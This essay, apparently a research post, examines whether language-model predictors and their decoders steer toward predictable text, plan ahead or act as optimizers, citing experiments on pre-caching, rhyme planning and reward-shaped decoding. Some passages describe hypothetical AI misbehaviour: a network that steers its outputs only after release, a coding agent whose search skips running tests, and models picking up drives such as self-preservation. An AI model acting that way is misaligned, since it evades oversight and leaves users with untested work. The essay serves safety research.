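So the argument depends on the text being fixed, not on how many future tokens the loss includes. Pretraining sums the loss over thousands of tokens but doesn't reward the model for making any of them easier to predict. Samples from a perfect predictor would be, on average, exactly as unpredictable as the text it learned from.

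Real networks can still give too much probability to predictable text. The translation models described earlier, for example, overestimated the probability of ending a text immediately. But such an error raises the loss on the training distribution, so training tends to correct it if the network can learn the difference.

### Limited capacity

The proof assumes a network that can represent any set of predictions. In a comment on janus's post, Caspar Oesterheld uses a toy model to show what changes without that assumption. The task is to predict z₁ from x, and then z₂ from x and z₁. The model has three parts:

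- f turns x into an internal summary
- g₁ predicts z₁ from the summary
- g₂ predicts z₂ from the summary and the true z₁

Training adjusts g₁ only to predict z₁, and g₂ only to predict z₂, but it adjusts f for both. If the summary is too small to hold everything useful, improving one prediction can worsen the other. Suppose it has room for only one of two facts. The first would reduce the loss on z₁ by 0.1 bits, and the second would reduce the loss on z₂ by 2 bits. Training favours keeping the second fact, even though this makes the prediction of z₁ slightly worse.

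The prediction of z₁ becomes vaguer, but it does not shift toward values that make z₂ easier to predict. Oesterheld imagines data in which z₁ = 0 always leads to z₂ = 0, while z₁ = 1 leads to something complicated. Training does not reward g₁ for predicting 0 more often.

It also gives g₁ no reason to pass extra information through its output, because g₂ receives the true z₁ in training, not g₁'s prediction. Suppose x is 10, z₁ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z₂ is the eleventh, 89. If g₂ were too weak to compute Fibonacci numbers, it could still add 55 to the ninth one, 34. But if g₁ output 55.0000000000034 to pass on the 34, this wouldn't help g₂ in training, and the extra digits would make the prediction of z₁ wrong.

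David Krueger asked whether a model with infinite capacity would still give up next-token accuracy. Oesterheld replied that it would not, since a model makes that trade only because its capacity is limited.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how large the trade is. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on texts of 64 tokens:

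| Version | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Later losses do not adjust earlier computation | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the current token, with earlier results supplied by the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Blocking the signal from later losses made predictions only a little worse, so most of what the network reuses from earlier positions was already useful at those positions. The third version, which never had to prepare for later tokens, did only 0.02 better than the ordinary model. The ordinary model therefore lost very little accuracy on the current token by preparing for later ones.

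The benefit of preparing for later tokens grew with model size in a second set of models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. janus describes the same trend in informal experiments with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures. The effect may be much larger in 2026 models. Whatever its size, it concerns how a network divides its computation, and does not lead training to reward steering.

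### Text that the model has influenced

The proof also fails if the model's outputs affect the text it is trained to predict. Reinforcement learning is the clearest case, since the model writes the text. If the score is the text's probability, as in Talwar and colleagues' training toward the power distribution, training rewards steering toward predictable text.

Pretraining data also contains more and more text written by language models. If earlier models wrote it, the data is still fixed during any one training run, so the proof applies. Developers would create a feedback loop if they released several models and kept the one that best predicted the text people then wrote. This would favour a model that had made the new text easier to predict.

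In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose Scientist AI, a predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true, and require that its training contain no such loops. No part of the training may reward, rank or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This also rules out choosing between saved versions by their accuracy after release. Observations made after release can enter only the fixed dataset of a later training run. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same design and says that the training of current frontier models, by contrast, does reward downstream effects.

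The predictor may still have to forecast events that depend on its own forecasts. In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the published forecast of that chance, when that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is correct once published, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish.

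If training scored such forecasts by log loss after publication, it would reward the extremes. The average loss is 1 bit at 1/2 but only 0.81 bits at 1/4 or 3/4, because the number's movements are easier to predict there. Log loss is an ordinary measure of accuracy, but here it would reward the forecaster for influencing what it forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues want training to treat futures alike if they would be equally likely if the forecasts had no influence. In the example, a predictor with this symmetry cannot pull the number toward +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally toward −5. They acknowledge that it could still hold the number near 0, which is its own mirror image. They also say the requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

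A model may also face this problem if it recognizes its own writing. janus says that larger models often detect that a language model is producing the text, because generated text drifts away from how people write. One commenter doubted this and another reported seeing the same thing, but neither janus nor the second commenter offered a controlled test. It is unclear what a model should predict once it identifies itself as the author.

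### A test for steering in InstructGPT

In 2022, two researchers looked for steering in InstructGPT, a family of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They wrote over a thousand prompts that asked the model to choose with equal probability between two answers. One answer was harmless and the other was toxic or false, and each had a neutral label such as "A" or "B". They measured the probability that the model assigned to each label as the next token.

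Three of the four InstructGPT models gave the label of the bad answer less probability than the other label. The original GPT-3 models split the probability almost evenly, and so did InstructGPT when both answers were harmless or both were bad. Since the label itself is harmless, the researchers first concluded that the models were avoiding it because of the text that would come next.

They later withdrew that conclusion, since a model could avoid "A" simply because the letter stands next to toxic words in the prompt. A reader objected more broadly that an ordinary language model should also avoid "A" if its prompt describes a dialogue in which the AI never says anything offensive. Choosing "A" would make offensive text likely, which does not fit the description, so "A" is an improbable next token and the model would avoid it for that reason alone.

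InstructGPT's training makes this objection stronger. OpenAI had trained most of the tested models to imitate text written by people and model outputs that raters had given the top score. Suppose a model originally starts its answers with "A" and "B" equally often, and raters approve all the "B" answers but only a tenth of the "A" answers. In the approved data, "A" comes first about 9% of the time. A model that predicts this data perfectly will avoid "A" because of how raters judged the complete answers, although its training only scored next-token predictions on fixed text.

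The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning changed the models' choices, but not that the models were trading accuracy now for accuracy later. (The prompts also combined only about 32 pairs of answers with 25 templates, so the results are less certain than a thousand prompts would suggest.)

The researchers also suggested a more direct test for models trained only on existing text. The test is to find a token that, like token B, rarely follows some prefix in the training data but leads to very predictable text, and then check the probability the model gives it. If the token follows the prefix once in 10,000 times, an accurate predictor gives it a probability of 1/10,000, and a model that steers would give it a higher one. They did not run this test, which would require searching an enormous training set for suitable cases.

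### What the trained network pursues

Even if training never rewards steering, the trained network might steer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites a system that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

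A predictor can be ambiguous in the same way. On fixed text, a network that aims to predict each token and one that aims for the highest long-run accuracy do best with the same predictions, because neither can change what comes later. They could behave differently once their outputs affect the text. The training loss would penalize a network that tried to steer the text during training, but not one that would do so only after release.

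Bengio and colleagues respond with an argument about how rare dangerous predictors are. They consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, and prove a bound of this form:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same loss, and C limits how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The argument is that R is tiny because random errors rarely combine to cause a particular harm, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards the harm.

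The bound follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so its usefulness depends on how small they are, which the paper does not measure. The machinery for planning that *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns about is one thing that could make C large.

The argument also does not apply to today's base models. Scientist AI would learn from data that separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and would not start from a pretrained language model. Bengio and colleagues think that training a model to imitate human text plausibly leads it to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, even before reinforcement learning.

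## Planning inside a model that emits one token at a time

Greedy decoding scores only the next token, but the network that supplies the probabilities may still compute information about later ones. It often has to, because the right next token depends on the words that follow it.

### An article that depends on the noun

When a user asks what you call someone who studies the stars, Anthropic's model Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", the network needs some information about the noun before writing it. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, gives this example in a comment quoted under *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post on the company's study of Claude.

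Suppose the noun will be "astronomer" with probability 0.8, "astrophysicist" with 0.1 and "stargazer" with 0.1. An accurate predictor then gives "An" a probability of 0.9 and "A" 0.1, which are the sums over continuations described earlier. Greedy decoding picks "An" without scoring any noun, but the 0.9 already depends on the nouns' probabilities.

The network favours "An" because it predicts what a writer with a noun already in mind would put first, not because "An" makes the next word easier to predict.

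### Would training favour internal search?

In 2020, John Maxwell argued in an online post that training might lead GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, to do something like beam search inside the network. His example is a rhyming poem about cheeses in which the most likely next word seems to be "orange". Almost nothing rhymes with "orange", so a poet would probably write something like "marigold". A network that tried out continuations would find many that rhyme with "marigold" and few that rhyme with "orange". It would therefore predict the poet's word better, and training strengthens computations that improve predictions.

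To make this testable, Maxwell described an amplified model. It runs beam search, takes the first word of each resulting continuation, and mixes these words into the ordinary next-token distribution. If the amplified model predicts real text better than the original, the original would benefit from doing the same thing internally. Maxwell worried that a network might learn to plan in order to predict text such as the solutions to chess problems, and then use that ability for other purposes. He suggested, as one remedy, skipping every training update that would move the model toward the amplified model's prediction.

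David Krueger replied that GPT-3 never trains on its own outputs, so its best prediction is the true conditional probability of the next token. That probability already takes all possible futures into account, so a model that has it gains nothing from search.

In the two-letter example, the true probability that the text starts with "b" is 0.60. Sampling whole texts from a correct model and counting first letters also gives 0.60. A beam of width 2 keeps "ab" (0.40) and "ba" (0.32), which would give "b" a probability of 0.32/0.72, or about 0.44. Mixing that estimate into the model's correct prediction would make the prediction less accurate.

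Krueger conceded that computing the true probability efficiently might sometimes involve approximating beam search. Maxwell agreed about perfect predictors, but replied that real ones are imperfect during and after training, so lookahead could help them.

An imperfect model can't correct its probability for "orange" just by averaging over its own continuations. The probabilities of everything that could follow the word sum to 1, whether or not any of it rhymes, so the average returns the original probability. An internal search would need some further signal, such as whether the next line rhymes or how probable the best continuation is. The probability of the best continuation is an unreliable signal, because it can also be low when there are many good ways to go on.

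Another commenter doubted that long lookahead is worthwhile in ordinary text, and compared language modelling to weather forecasting, where even the best forecast gets much worse with every step. The commenter argued that people write to tell readers something they could not have guessed, so an imagined continuation soon differs from the real one. Maxwell replied that lookahead only has to be good enough to improve the next prediction. The commenter still saw no reason why a network would split its work into a predictor and a search, given the small benefit and the many parameters the search would use.

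A third commenter suggested that networks instead rely on concepts that span many tokens, such as the cadence of a sentence or a half-finished idiom. Maxwell found this less worrying because a network could not easily reuse such habits to plan in an unfamiliar domain.

Nobody in the exchange reported running the test. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) comes close, since it gave networks possible future text to read before predicting the next token. These networks beat ordinary transformers with more parameters on several tasks. But on some of those tasks, according to the paper, the benefit may have come from the extra computation rather than from the content of the possible future text.

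### Preparing for later tokens

A network can also help its later predictions without searching, by computing something now that it will need later. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. In their alternative explanation, "breadcrumbs", the network computes only what helps with the current token, and some of it happens to be useful for later tokens too.

They first built a task in which pre-caching pays. At each position, the network sees a random number xₙ and a switch. If the switch is off, the right output is xₙ itself. If it is on, which happens with probability p, the right output is

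sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

The sine of the current number can affect only the answers at the next ten positions, not the current one. A small two-layer network can compute and store one sine per position, then add up ten stored sines when an answer requires them, but it has difficulty computing ten sines at once.

Wu and colleagues trained one network normally and another without letting later errors adjust earlier computation. The second network is myopic in the sense of computation. These are the losses, divided by p:

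| Probability that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26, so the myopic network learned little or nothing about the sums. The ordinary network had each sine available after its first layer, at the position where the number appeared. It learned to compute these sines even at p = 1%, when about 90% of them are never used (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

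On real text, the same comparison gave the small differences reported earlier. The myopic version of GPT-2 did better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, where it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but it fell behind as the passage grew.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a simple linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the internal state of Gemma 2, a Google model, then checked which internal features the map relied on. At every distance, features that seemed to come from pre-caching contributed less than those that helped with the immediate prediction. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation. It also means that reading a future token from a network's internal state does not show that the network was preparing for it.

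### Planned rhymes

Stronger evidence of planning comes from changing a model's internal state and seeing what it then writes. Researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and with greedy decoding it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to some concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of "like", several words before the rhyme. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

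The researchers then intervened at the line break:

- When they suppressed "rabbit", the middle of the line changed to suit "habit".
- When they added "green" to a couplet about moonlight, the second line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."
- In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

In the carrot poem, the intervention changed the last word only when it was applied at the line break. This fits a plan formed at one point better than a general tendency toward certain words.

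So a decoder with no lookahead produced a line that the network had organized around its last word. The plan is short, however, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been trained further after pretraining, so we can't tell from the experiment which stage produced the planning. Olah's argument about "An" suggests that training on prediction alone would reward at least a little planning.

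### How quickly foresight fades

Most text has no rhyme to aim for. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, measured foresight in chains of thought on 12 tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to general knowledge. They trained probes (small add-on networks) to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning from a model's internal state at each token. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning.

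For the next two tokens, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter model had the right token among its top five predictions more than half the time. Accuracy then fell for tokens further ahead, except on tasks with very regular solutions. Some of this decline would occur even if the model planned perfectly, because the decoder samples each token, so later ones are not yet settled.

That excuse doesn't apply to the final answer in their parity task, which asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The prompt fixes the answer from the start, and the models work it out by counting through the digits. This is how much probability the probe gave the right answer on the way:

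| Digits still to count | 7B model trained on the task | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Until the last digit, the probe detected nothing about the answer in the network's state (guessing would give 0.50). Xu and colleagues call this a "myopic" horizon, meaning that the computation extends only a short way ahead.

On knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. But these predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it skipped the reasoning, so Xu and colleagues interpret them as a vague impression of the answer. The probe was mostly poor at predicting the reasoning's total length. It succeeded on parity, where that length is typically proportional to the length of the sequence given in the prompt.

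A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since the network might store it in a form the probe can't decode. Averages over whole chains of thought could also hide a plan that exists only at a few tokens, as the rhyme did at the line break. How far ahead a model plans also depends on what it was trained on. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found a short planning horizon in small models trained on text from an artificial grammar and a longer one in models trained to find paths.

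### A first step that training fails to teach

Next-token training can also fail completely at path-finding. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) designed a task with a single difficult choice. The network receives a graph whose connections are listed in random order. Several arms run outward from a start node, and one of them ends at a target. The network has to write out that arm from start to target.

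*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) gives an example of a graph with twelve arms, where the answer is the path 29, 12, 6, 59, 2. Only the step from 29 to 12 requires planning, because the network has to trace the arm backward from the target to find the right neighbour of 29. But in training, the prefix always contains the correct earlier nodes, so after 12 the network can get 6 by looking up one connection, and it can get the remaining nodes the same way.

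The network quickly learns this lookup, and after that only one token in each example provides a training signal for planning. In practice it never learns the first step and picks an arm at random, so with twelve arms it is right about one time in twelve.

A decoder can't easily fix this. If the network gives all twelve first steps the same probability, greedy decoding and beam search have no basis for choosing among them. A tree search could try every arm and check which one reaches the target, but that check would have to use something other than the model's probabilities.

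Nagarajan and Bachmann saw the failure in both transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network. They report preliminary success with "teacherless" training, which replaces the correct earlier nodes with dummy tokens so that the network must predict several steps at once.

They took the failure as a warning about next-token prediction in general. Frydenlund argues that this conclusion is too broad. In his experiments, standard training still failed on graphs with as few as nine nodes, but small changes made the task learnable. One change was to hide some of the earlier nodes during training. If "12" is hidden, the network has to find "6" by working backward from the target, through 59. Finding "12" requires mostly the same computation, so the network now learns parts of the difficult step by learning to predict the easier tokens. Listing each arm's connections in order also helped, even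 when no nodes were hidden.

None of these fixes worked reliably on larger graphs. Still, the results suggest that next-token training can teach a network to look ahead if parts of the same computation also help it predict other tokens. Ordinary text may often meet this condition, unlike a puzzle with one isolated choice.

### What outcome training adds

Outcome training scores the complete text, so it rewards a good first step even if the model could not have learned that step from the tokens that follow. The effect on next-token probabilities follows from the earlier formula for ideal training, in which a text's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β).

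Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, explain why this is the optimum whichever algorithm the developer uses. Let P be the original model, π the model in training and r(y) the reward for a text y. Maximizing the average reward minus the penalty for departing from P is the same as minimizing

average over texts y from π of [log (π(y | x)/P(y | x)) − r(y)/β]

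Call the formula's distribution π*, so that log π* = log P + r/β − log Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this in gives

average of log (π(y | x)/π*(y | x)) − log Z

The average is never negative, and it is zero only if π equals π*. Training cannot change Z, so π* is the best possible result.

To get from texts to tokens, let c be the output so far. Define W(c) as the average of e^(r/β) over all the ways the original model might complete the text after c. The texts that begin with c then have a total probability under π* of P(c | x) × W(c)/Z. Dividing the total for c followed by v by the total for c gives

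π*(v | x, c) = P(v | x, c) × W(c v)/W(c)

The new probability of a token is therefore its old probability multiplied by a term for expected future reward. More exactly, β log W lies between the average reward that the original model would get from that point and the highest reward it could get. It is close to the average if β is large and close to the maximum if β is small. (The lookahead factor in the power distribution is the special case where the reward is the text's own log-probability, suitably scaled.)

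Suppose a model can open its reply to a mathematics problem with either an answer or some working. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.25.

| Opening | Original probability | Right in the end | W | Probability after ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | 0.8 | 10% | 6.4 | 0.34 |
| Some working | 0.2 | 90% | 49.2 | 0.66 |

With greedy decoding, the original model starts with an answer, but after training it starts with its working. The decoder still looks no further than the next token, but its choices now reflect an objective that covers the whole text, because training has put that objective into the weights. Such a model is no longer blind to consequences, since it favours a token because of what tends to follow it.

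The original probabilities still matter. If the model had opened with working only 5% of the time before training, greedy decoding would still open with an answer after ideal training, however small β was. The original odds against working would be nineteen to one, and W for working is at most nine times W for an answer, so an answer would remain the more likely opening.

### Searching a model that already holds a reward

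Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) reach the same result in *From r to Q* through reinforcement-learning theory, where a Q-function gives the total future reward expected after an action. They show that a network's raw scores for the possible next tokens are an optimal Q-function for some reward. This holds for every language model, including base models, so by itself it is weak evidence about what a model pursues. It becomes informative when the developer chose the reward beforehand.

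Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. By the formula above, the ratio of a token's probability after training to its probability before is W(c v)/W(c), which is above 1 if the token improves the prospects for reward. In a single hand-picked example, researchers took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The trained model's ratios were low at the false details and elsewhere about the same as in the correct summary, although people had compared only whole summaries.

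The same formula changes what sequence-level maximization looks for. The mode of an ideally trained model is the text with the highest

r(y) + β log P(y | x)

Beam search on such a model is therefore partly a search for reward. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a summarizing model with 2.8 billion parameters, using GPT-4 as the judge. Compared with greedy decoding, a beam of width 5 raised the model's win rate against the reference summaries by 10–15%. With wider beams, the summaries became extremely long and won less often. They took this as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward, much as exact search exploits errors in a base model's probabilities.

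Real training only approximates the ideal, and the formula doesn't require the network to work out W by simulating possible continuations. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a parity model that counts digits one at a time. Counting earns a reward only at the end, yet the probe detected no trace of the answer until the count was complete. The lookahead happened during training, when the model wrote out whole answers and the reward made useful openings more probable. A network can therefore favour a token because of its later results without computing those results when it produces the token.

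## What kind of optimizer the model and decoder form

Whether a model and its decoder together count as an optimizer depends on whether "optimizer" describes what a system achieves or how it works.

### Search, selection and control

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a good design. Training is an optimizer because it searches over a network's parameters, but the network it produces may or may not be one.

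This is one of several definitions. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Evan Hubinger called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" and described the paper's definition as very mechanistic.

Abram Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that the definition of optimization leaves out half of what people mean by the word. It covers selection, where a process can try any option, gets feedback on each, and is judged only by its final choice. It omits control, where a process follows a single path and every step affects what it can do next. A heat-seeking missile is a control process because it cannot fly a second route to compare. A chess program combines the two because it cannot take back a move in the game but chooses each move by searching.

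Exact search and beam search are selection, because the texts they discard have no effect. Greedy decoding and sampling have the form of control, since they write one text and cannot revise it. Fixed-horizon lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search resemble the chess program, because they search, commit to a token, and search again.

| Decoder | What it searches | What it scores | How far the score reaches | Where the objective sits |
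|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Nothing | Nothing | Does not apply | Nowhere |
| Greedy, base model | Possible next tokens | Next-token probability | The next token | Decoder |
| Greedy, outcome-trained model | Possible next tokens | Next-token probability, shaped by reward | The next token, but training scored whole texts | Mostly the weights |
| Fixed-horizon lookahead | Strings of h tokens | Probability of the string | h tokens | Decoder |
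| Beam search | Extensions of k partial texts | Probability of the text so far, often corrected for length | No fixed distance | Decoder |
| Exact search | All complete texts | Probability of the whole text | The end of the text | Decoder |
| Power sampling | Rewritten drafts | Ratio of the drafts' probabilities, with a correction | The end of the draft | Decoder |
| Tree search with an outside value | Branching continuations | Estimated quality of the finished text | The end of the text, if the estimate is good | Decoder or separate scorer |

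Greedy decoding meets the 2019 definition of an optimizer at each step, because it compares every possible token using an explicit score, but it doesn't meet the definition for the whole text, because it never scores the text as a whole.

Searching for a probable text fits what Hubinger and colleagues call hard-coded optimization, where programmers write the search and the network supplies only the objective function. Here the network supplies the probabilities, and the decoder's code contains the instruction to maximize their product. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that hard-coding a search may make training less likely to produce a network that searches internally, because internal search would then improve the results less. That could apply if developers trained the network and the search together. Pretraining runs no decoder, so adding beam search afterwards cannot affect whether pretraining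 produces such a network.

### Selection in bits

The 2019 paper measures optimization power by how many times an optimizer halves the space of options, with each halving counting as one bit. It also gives a rough model of when searching at run time is worthwhile. Suppose training can apply P bits in total, spread over N situations that each need a different solution. If training spends f(x) of those bits on building a network that can itself apply x bits of search, each situation gets

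(P − f(x))/N + x

The second term matters more as the situations become more varied. When programmers write the search themselves, f(x) is zero, which helps explain why adding a decoder can be an attractive way to improve a system.

To count a decoder's bits of selection, we need a baseline for what would happen without selection. Random strings of tokens are a poor baseline because the count then includes selection that came from training. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 2¹⁵⁶¹ strings of 100 tokens. A text of that length at 2 bits per token has probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, so at most 2²⁰⁰ texts can be at least as probable. Compared with random strings, the text reflects at least 1,361 bits of selection, even if the decoder only sampled it from the model.

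A plain sample from the same model is a better baseline, because it isolates the decoder's contribution:

selection = −log₂ (chance that a plain sample is at least as probable as the output)

In the two-letter example, where "ab" has probability 0.40, "ba" 0.32 and "bb" 0.28, greedy decoding returns "ba". A plain sample is at least as probable as "ba" 72% of the time, so greedy decoding applies 0.47 bits of selection. Returning the mode, "ab", applies 1.32 bits.

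| Decoder | Selection in bits |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.68 on average |
| Sampling at temperature 1/4 | 0.47 on average |
| Greedy decoding | 0.47 |
| Power distribution, α = 4 | 0.92 on average |
| Exact search | 1.32 |

Plain sampling scores above zero because some samples are probable by luck. Greedy decoding does worse than that here.

For long texts, where ties are rare and no single text has much probability, one random sample has about 1.44 bits of selection on average. Drawing n samples and keeping the most probable one gives an average of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/ln 2 bits, which is 4.9 bits for 16 samples. If there is a single mode, its selection equals its negative log-probability, so an empty translation that is the mode with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes 13.3 bits. Selection measures how hard a text would be to produce by chance, not how good it is.

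The number of bits also doesn't show how the decoder found the text. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, greedy decoding returns the mode, 100 heads, which is about 74 bits. It does so without comparing any two sequences, and no flip affects a later one. In Demski's terms, this is control that hits a tiny target without any search over whole texts. A high number of bits is therefore no evidence that a decoder chose a token for its effect on later tokens.

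### A system that responds to its own later text

A more direct test is to keep the model's next-token probabilities fixed and change only its predictions for later tokens. If the choice of next token changes, whatever makes that choice is not consequence-blind.

In the earlier example with tokens A and B, a decoder that maximizes the probability of the whole text chooses the improbable B, because the most likely token at each of the ten steps after B has probability 0.95. If only that probability were lowered to 0.5, the same as after A, the probability of the best text starting with B would fall from 0.006 to about 0.00001, and the decoder would choose A.

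The change does not affect greedy decoding or sampling. It also does not affect an accurate predictor, because that predictor's probability for B depends only on how often B follows this prefix.

So when a consequence-blind predictor is combined with a decoder that maximizes whole-text probability, the resulting system takes into account how its choices affect its own later text, and it chooses B because of what B leads to. This requires no hidden goal in the network and no further training.

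Adding a decoder changes the system but leaves the predictor as it was. This matters for safety work because anything researchers have learned about the network's internal computation remains true when someone runs beam search on it. In *FAQ*, a set of questions and answers on what porby calls goal agnosticism, porby recommends drawing a box around the particular agent under discussion. A training process may have preferences that the trained model lacks, and a character that the model writes may have different ones. The network and decoder together need their own box, since the network can be "consequence-blind" even when the system that people use is not.

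A more important limit is that the objective is the probability of a text rather than a state of the world. The prompt and the weights fix the score of every possible text before the search begins, so outside changes, such as more computers or more predictable users, cannot raise those scores. Both might help an agent that pursued long-run accuracy. The search can also take into account only the consequences that the model predicts. Demski makes the general point that a search inside a controller can do only as well as its model of the environment allows. The argument therefore falls far short of showing that beam search turns a predictor into an agent with aims in the world.

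The best text by this objective is also often empty, as Stahlberg and Byrne found in translation, and a dangerous planner would hardly write nothing. But this result depends on using plain probability with a base model or something close to it. Length normalization removes the empty text's advantage, and outcome training probably does too, because an empty answer rarely earns much reward.

Practical decoders maximize whole-text probability only weakly. Beam search often misses the mode, a narrow beam soon drops an opening like B, and chat assistants mostly sample. Likelihood search therefore probably steers current products only slightly toward predictable text. This is less reassuring for searches that use other scores. Developers gave up wide beams because the results were poor, so they have a reason to search harder when a better score means that a wider search improves the results, as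 the trained scorer did for Dalal and colleagues.

### The same search as imitator and planner

A system from robotics research shows how much a decoder's output depends on the score it maximizes. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the Trajectory Transformer, on recorded behaviour written as a sequence of states, actions and rewards. It learned to predict the next element, much as a language model predicts the next token. They then ran beam search on the model.

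When beam search scores sequences by log-probability, it finds a likely continuation of the recorded behaviour, so the system imitates that behaviour. Scoring by predicted reward instead makes the same search, with the same network, look for actions that earn a high reward. A controller can carry out the first action of the best sequence and then search again from the new state, as the chess program does.

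Suppose a network has learned from recordings of drivers at a junction:

- Most drivers go straight on and earn nothing.
- A few turn right, which earns 5 points at once and nothing later.
- A few turn left, which earns 1 point at each of the next 20 steps.

A search for the most probable sequence goes straight on. A search for the most reward over three steps turns right, which earns 5 points instead of 3. Janner and colleagues warn that using beam search to maximize reward risks this kind of "myopic behavior". Here "myopic" describes the decoder's horizon, not the network's training. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), their planner also uses estimates of the reward-to-go, the total reward still to come. With an accurate estimate, the search turns left and earns 20 points instead of 5.

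*Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023), a thesis that covers the same planner, reports results competitive with the best earlier methods for learning from recorded data. The network had learned only to predict the recordings, including their rewards, and the decoder added the goal of maximizing reward.

The network predicted the rewards, however, so the decoder did not supply the whole objective. The Trajectory Transformer's search scores a sequence by how much reward the actions it describes would bring, whereas likelihood search on text scores a sequence by its probability, regardless of what it describes.

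A user can also put the objective in the prefix. The survey describes a related system, the decision transformer, in which the user supplies a target for the total reward and the network predicts the action to take given that target and the current state. After each step, the system subtracts the reward it received from the target. If the target is 20 and the first action earns 1, the next prediction is for a target of 19. The decoder does not search, so the system does not meet the 2019 definition unless the network searches internally, although its actions are still directed at a total that the user chose.

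### When the text acts on the world

The limits on the main argument weaken when a model's text causes actions. When a model uses tools, some of its text is commands, and the results of those commands are added to the prefix.

Suppose a model is working on a program. Token A starts a command that runs the tests, whose output is hard to predict. Token B starts a sentence saying that the tests are unnecessary, and the rest of the transcript is then routine. With the same probabilities as before, a search for the most likely complete transcript chooses B and skips the tests. The search still maximizes only the probability of the text, but leaves the program untested as a side effect.

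If a search over transcripts maximizes over everything that follows a token, it also selects the highest-scoring user replies and tool outputs, even though the decoder controls neither. The same problem arises when the score is reward. Suppose one action earns 1 point for certain, and another earns 10 points with probability 0.1 and loses 10 otherwise. The second action loses 8 points on average, but a search that ranks sequences by reward alone still ranks it higher if the lucky outcome is in the beam. To plan properly, a decoder has to maximize over its own actions and average over the outcomes it doesn't control.

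Some searches try each branch and score what actually happens instead of relying on predicted results. For example, a search can run candidate programs in an isolated copy of a computer. The objective then concerns something outside the text. This is still selection, because a failed attempt in the isolated copy leaves the other branches as they were. But if the branches send emails or move money, the search becomes a control process, because discarding a branch does not undo what it did.

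A developer can also use a predictor to plan, by predicting the result of each of several actions and taking the action with the best one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns about a planner that picks the action predicted to lead to the most happy people. If the predictor only forecasts what cameras will show, the planner may choose an action that makes people look happy on camera. This can happen even if the predictor is perfectly accurate and has no preference about the outcome, because the loop around it selects actions by their predicted consequences.

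Predictions that influence what they predict are a harder case, because the model may affect the world even if no one gives it a tool. porby accepts that accuracy may not determine which of several such predictions a model makes, but argues in the FAQ that even a short prompt implies a lot about how the text should continue, so a predictor will seldom have a choice.

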